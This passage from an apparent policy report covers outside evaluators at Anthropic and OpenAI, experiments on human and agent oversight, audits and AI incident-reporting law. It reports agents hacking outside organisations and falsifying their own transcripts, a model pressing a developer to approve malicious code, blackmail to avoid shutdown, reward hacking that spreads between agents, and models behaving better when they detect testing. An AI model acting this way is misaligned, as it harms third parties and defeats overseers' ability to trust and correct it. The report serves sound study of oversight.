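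Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff work on site with company equipment and access similar to an employee's; other evaluators get less | Each assessor gets selected models, records and staff for an agreed purpose |
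| Pay | METR's standard policy is to take none for independent assessments; Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask for delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can have confidential information removed; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how this affected their conclusions |

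*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto, which is a real improvement. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's August report, but it did not do so or redact anything. That review was also fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

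The power to redact can still take away much of a report's value. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* describes this power more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what is missing, but for much of the evidence they have to trust METR's judgement.

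At OpenAI, the arguments have been mostly about assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most potential whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

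Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the team's right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement. The team will write two reports, and OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can say so. This is useful protection, although readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI declined because the information was wrong, secret or embarrassing.

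Transluce has only six weeks for its pilot assessment at OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will disclose which requests for more access OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

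The rule against publishing results on internal-only models leaves a serious gap. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public or the next potential victim.

METR's planned work at OpenAI would cover some of what the August agreement excluded. Mowshowitz quotes a plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and to set its own priorities within the agreed access. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. METR's search could show whether the behaviour behind the July attack is common in training. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but concludes the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

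METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four intrusions, but it does not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. Its October and November reports on Anthropic dealt with other subjects. For now, Anthropic's revised explanation of the intrusions rests on the company's own research.

### How independent are they?

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but money can create conflicts in other ways. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's independence is also in doubt. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's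 researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks makes the work look a lot like contracting.

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have other conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, these conflicts of interest would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

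The argument about authority seems the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot remove them. The argument about social ties is fair but harder to act on, because few people understand these models well enough to investigate them and many of those people know each other. In METR's favor, it has published findings that were awkward for both companies, and it discloses who could redact each report. Gyges shows that METR can't replace a regulator, but not that its work has no value.

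### Who reviews the evaluators

Evaluators have helped cause some of the incidents that people now want them to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) states that all four intrusions by its models happened in tests built by the same outside partner. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts during a UK AI Security Institute test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

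The institute's case also suggests that comparing separate studies of the same incident is a promising way to check an evaluator. The institute and Anthropic each published a study of the incident in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models could tell they were being evaluated. Someone who read only one study might have taken its explanation as settled. The two organizations also had different interests. Anthropic would benefit if the improvement were real, while the institute had allowed the internet access that made the incident possible.

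In August, METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts missed a case. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and each new evaluator adds another place where those secrets could leak.

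Developers have started to supervise evaluators in return. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators. The requirements are hard to object to after four intrusions, but they give Anthropic another reason to cite if it wants to exclude an evaluator it dislikes.

A shared standard would make such exclusions easier to challenge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Knowing those conditions helps readers judge how free an evaluator was, but other researchers need to be able to repeat its tests to judge how well it did the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said expertise and repeatable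 tests matter alongside access.

### An accident board for AI

Some researchers would replace invited investigators with a public body like the NTSB, which can require a company to hand over evidence after a crash. Such a board would choose its own dates and questions. In the Hugging Face case, it could have asked why staff let the test continue after the June alert, a question the agreement put out of scope. It could also have ordered OpenAI to preserve the main model for controlled experiments.

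A board could investigate companies that would never invite outside investigators. Voluntary arrangements produce the most information about the developers most willing to be examined, who may not be the most dangerous. A board could also combine evidence from both sides of an incident. In the Medicare case, no independent body is known to have examined both the Australian government's emails and OpenAI's record of the agent's reasoning.

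Opponents can argue that forcing companies to hand over evidence would make them less candid. OpenAI gave the investigators over 1,000 unredacted transcripts within weeks, while a company facing a subpoena might let its lawyers decide what to release and keep fewer records in future. Keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, as US law does for the NTSB's, would partly solve this problem. The board would also need a rule requiring developers to keep agents' logs for a set period, or they could legally delete the evidence before anyone asked for it.

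Speed is a more practical difficulty. The NTSB took about 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, whereas Wijk and colleagues published theirs 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A developer might replace its models several times in 20 months. Publishing early factual reports, as the NTSB also does, would help. But a board would still have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work. It would probably need to borrow experts from METR and similar groups, who would bring their social ties with them.

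A board would also need a threshold for opening a case, because it could not investigate all the tens of thousands of episodes that the two companies were reportedly examining in September. It might start with cases in which an agent entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. Even in those cases, a national board would have limited reach. An Australian board, for example, could not easily compel a company in California to produce an agent's transcripts.

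Cotra's argument suggests another reason for caution about what such a board could achieve. Aviation investigators can compare a failure with detailed engineering standards, but AI companies and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Cotra concludes that outsiders should concentrate for now on producing evidence instead of certifying companies' safety claims. This objection applies much less to a board that investigates accidents than to one that declares AI systems safe, because investigating an accident is one way to produce the evidence that future standards would need.

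The case for compulsory access is therefore strongest for a small number of serious incidents, where a company has the most to lose from a full account. Even a board with a subpoena would have had some of the same problems as the investigators at OpenAI. It would still have needed AI agents to read billions of words of transcripts, some of them falsified.

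## Experiments on supervision and on audits

Experimenters can repeat a situation and change one thing at a time, such as using a more careful supervisor or a different team of agents. Investigators of a real failure can't do this, so they have to guess how much the supervision mattered. However, experiments are usually less realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for relying on "mostly artificial verification tasks".

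### Doctors and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

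Training people to use AI critically doesn't fully protect them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

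AI advice can still help doctors on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians an AI system's answers to dermatology questions, with cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

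Citations, which should help people check a system, can also make some of its errors more convincing. When a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a cited source seemed to support the system, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive.

Some studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they divide by a different total. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from following wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so its errors led to harm about 10% of the time, which is still far better than the mammogram result. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts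 abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The share of a system's errors that people catch is the most useful figure for judging oversight, because it depends much less on how often the system errs.

### Biased recommendations

Unfair recommendations are harder to catch because each one can look reasonable by itself. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. About a third chose without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw those of a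 "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic one. Those who chose alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women, even though the researchers had warned that relying on it could lead to discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't call this automation bias, because people followed the advice only weakly. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants also kept acting on their own preferences, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. So a biased system can shift many decisions even when no one defers to it much.

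Participants earned a few euros, depending on how well their chosen applicants did in simple tasks, such as adding numbers. The generic model predicted performance more accurately, so participants had a financial reason to follow it. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict, since participants said in later interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

A University of Washington experiment found much stronger deference. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people given recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. However, HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* notes that the qualified candidates had equal credentials. A recommendation could easily decide the choice between such candidates.

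### People supervising agents

An AI agent gives its supervisor far more to check than a single recommendation does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

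A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Both groups are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Better displays may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

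Evidence from real work is scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments in which a person worked with several agents. The person made a useful contribution by checking whether results made physical sense, but detected only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents caught many errors by reading code and logs.

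### What this means for oversight laws

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human supervisors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let supervisors interpret the output, override it, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign trained staff with enough authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that effective oversight could protect people better than simply including a human in every decision, which is a natural reading of what Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

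In most of these experiments, people already had the authority to override the system. They failed because they didn't notice its errors, so more authority would not have helped. General warnings also seem to have little effect, since the Pakistani physicians had taken a course and the Joint Research Centre had told its participants about the bias.

More specific warnings may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed cases with AI recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw neither. But this remedy adds automation, and it would fail if the other models made the same mistake.

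The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* suggests checking whether oversight works before relying on it. It mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, so oversight can work. For example, a deployer could mix known errors into its staff's normal work and count how many they catch. Regulators would learn more from that number than from a written assurance that a person reviews every case.

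### Less approval and more overreach

The most direct test of supervision measured the effect of having people approve fewer of an agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's actions while it worked with people who wrote rules for it in advance. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live review did. Only 16 participants had written rules, so the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points.

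This supports the idea that less supervision lets more failures through. But even under close supervision, people reviewing actions as they came up approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones (40%).

Ordinary users often stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Adding approval steps may therefore reduce supervision if people respond by switching them all off.

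### Responsibility in teams of agents

A deployer can also assign a job to a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

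It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. The lowest possible average cost was therefore

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

Each agent or team had to decide how many missed cases to risk for the sake of savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

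In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the same team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

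That calculation suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. A language model labelled the behaviours after seeing each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels despite instructions to ignore it. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for all the agents. This suggests that how people divide work among agents matters a great deal. Neither the single agents nor the groups had human supervision, so its absence alone cannot explain the gap between them.

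The study covered only Claude models and deliberately set goals that could not all be met. In the researchers' view, a team that missed more sepsis cases had made a worse trade-off but had not broken a rule.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that broke a rule. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six models, all preregistered (Vaid recorded the plans in advance). Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

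| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, recorded as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid's experiments compared similar agents that had and hadn't seen others misbehave, a comparison missing from the Hugging Face attack, and showed that exposure can cause cheating. They also showed that catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading, since the reviewer approved only one of 172 and a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

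Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission. Of 68 agents working alone, with no teammate's work to copy, 30 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. An accepted cheat also shows agents a method that works, which could explain why many copied rejected cheats. The statement about passing tests could also have seemed to contradict the rule against cheating, so unclear instructions may be part of the problem.

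Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In those where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always persist.

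The 94% figure shouldn't be read as a general rate for AI agents, because many of the main results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model cheats more may depend on the task.

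### Whether tests predict ordinary use

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known example of alarming behaviour in an artificial test. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

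Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards no longer resorted to blackmail in this test. But Claude Opus 4.7 still broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test in 2026. Some good behaviour may also depend on the model recognising that it is being tested, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when Anthropic suppressed internal signs of that recognition.

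Ordinary users also tend to give agents less freedom than experimenters do. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's research, concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. In medicine, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients that found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught them.

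Experiments are therefore much better at identifying conditions that make failure more likely than at estimating how often it happens. Even so, a developer whose agents share a record of accepted work now has good reason to check its contents.

### Audits that named companies

The strongest evidence that outside audits change systems comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photo. The photos showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

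Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, using results from August 2018, about six months after *Gender Shades* named the three companies. They also tested two other companies.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
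| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved substantially and did better than the other two, Amazon and Kairos. Public naming probably contributed, but without earlier results for those two, nobody can tell how much they improved over the same period. The named companies also knew which photos the auditors had used, so they may have improved more on those photos than on other faces. Before-and-after studies with a comparison group are still rare, which makes this small study unusually important.

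### New York's hiring audits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) summarises New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using some automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

Audits under the law report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although the employer may face claims under ordinary discrimination law.

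Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such tools, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to decide that it doesn't, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

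In December 2025, the New York State comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

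The comptroller examined whether the city enforced the law and did not measure whether hiring tools became fairer, but the contrast with *Gender Shades* suggests why the law achieved so little. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies, ran the same test on each and published the results without asking permission. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, and outsiders usually can't test the tool themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's company sells audits, yet their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists data reliability among the law's challenges.

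Even a reliable audit of a hiring tool could miss discrimination by the people who use it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode a fair model to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI. For hiring, that would mean comparing the applicants the tool recommends with those the employer hires.

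## Reporting duties and enforcement by governments

Employers in New York City largely decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law requires an audit. Developers make a similar judgement under laws on reporting AI failures, because they usually learn of a failure first and have to work out whether it meets the reporting threshold. Most thresholds depend on how much harm the failure caused. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so lawyers can argue that developers had no duty to report most of those break-ins.

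### The main rules

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most powerful ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefit agencies use to make decisions about people.

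California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have similar laws for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Rule | Deadline after the company becomes aware | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
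| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

It is unclear when the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act takes effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth section. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’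 deal* lists incident reporting among the duties of the high-risk regime, and the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The reporting duty therefore probably has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

Once it applies, the European Commission's *Article 73* will allow a company to send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. But the company must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

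### What counts as serious

The EU definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

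This definition is wider than the American one because it covers fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment system that unlawfully rejected older applicants could cause a serious incident in the EU without physically hurting anyone. DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers of the most powerful models a more detailed way to comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code gives signatories two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a cyberattack), ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The first report can leave out the root cause, but the company must update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving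 the incident.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the three American laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a catastrophic risk that materialises, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Finally, even if no one is harmed, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

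Arnold and Llerena call a threshold of 50 victims exceptionally high for a duty as cheap and basic as reporting. Governments would hear about a disaster of that size even without a reporting law.

### Three incidents, five definitions

The table below applies each definition to three incidents from 2026: the Hugging Face break-in, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, and the visa applications that Anthropic's models submitted to the State Department. It treats all the laws as if they were in force, although the New York and Illinois laws were not yet, and leaves aside for now whether the EU rules cover research.

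| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, according to California officials | Almost certainly not | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, within five days | Possibly, if the breach was "serious" | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No; not a high-risk system | No; not a high-risk system | No; not a high-risk system |
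| Federal guidance of October 2026 (voluntary) | Yes | Probably | Probably |

The Hugging Face case is the hardest to decide under the state laws. No one was hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena considered every part of that category uncertain, noting that nothing public yet showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators have since found that some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI had also designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The remaining obstacle is showing that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to do from a break-in with limited damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published in September by an AI policy research centre,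 reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold.

In Europe, the same attack doesn't clearly fit any of the four harms in the Act. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice is much clearer because it names cyberattacks. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

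In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the code's five-day limit applied, a report was due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. But that report would have gone to Brussels. These laws require developers to inform governments, and a developer could comply without telling the organisation its agent broke into.

Only the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA appears to cover all three incidents, because it defines them by what the agent did. Hoefer explains that a control incident must involve significant uninstructed actions, but these need not affect anyone outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident, although lawyers could argue about whether 20 incomplete applications were "significant". This definition is the most directly about autonomy of the five, but companies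 don't have to follow it.

### Whether the EU rules cover research

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not placed on the market. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be isolated.

The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has also said developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach doesn't give companies legal certainty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher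 quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is product legislation, based on ideas such as "placing on the market".

The Commission's argument is stronger for a model that eventually goes on sale, since its lifecycle includes the tests before release. It is weaker for the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never planned to release. But developers often run unreleased models with fewer safeguards than their products have, so exempting such models would leave developers with the fewest legal duties when an escape could do the most harm. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. His concern is a good reason to amend the law if necessary, but a court might still decide that the current wording exempts the research.

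### The AI Office's first cases

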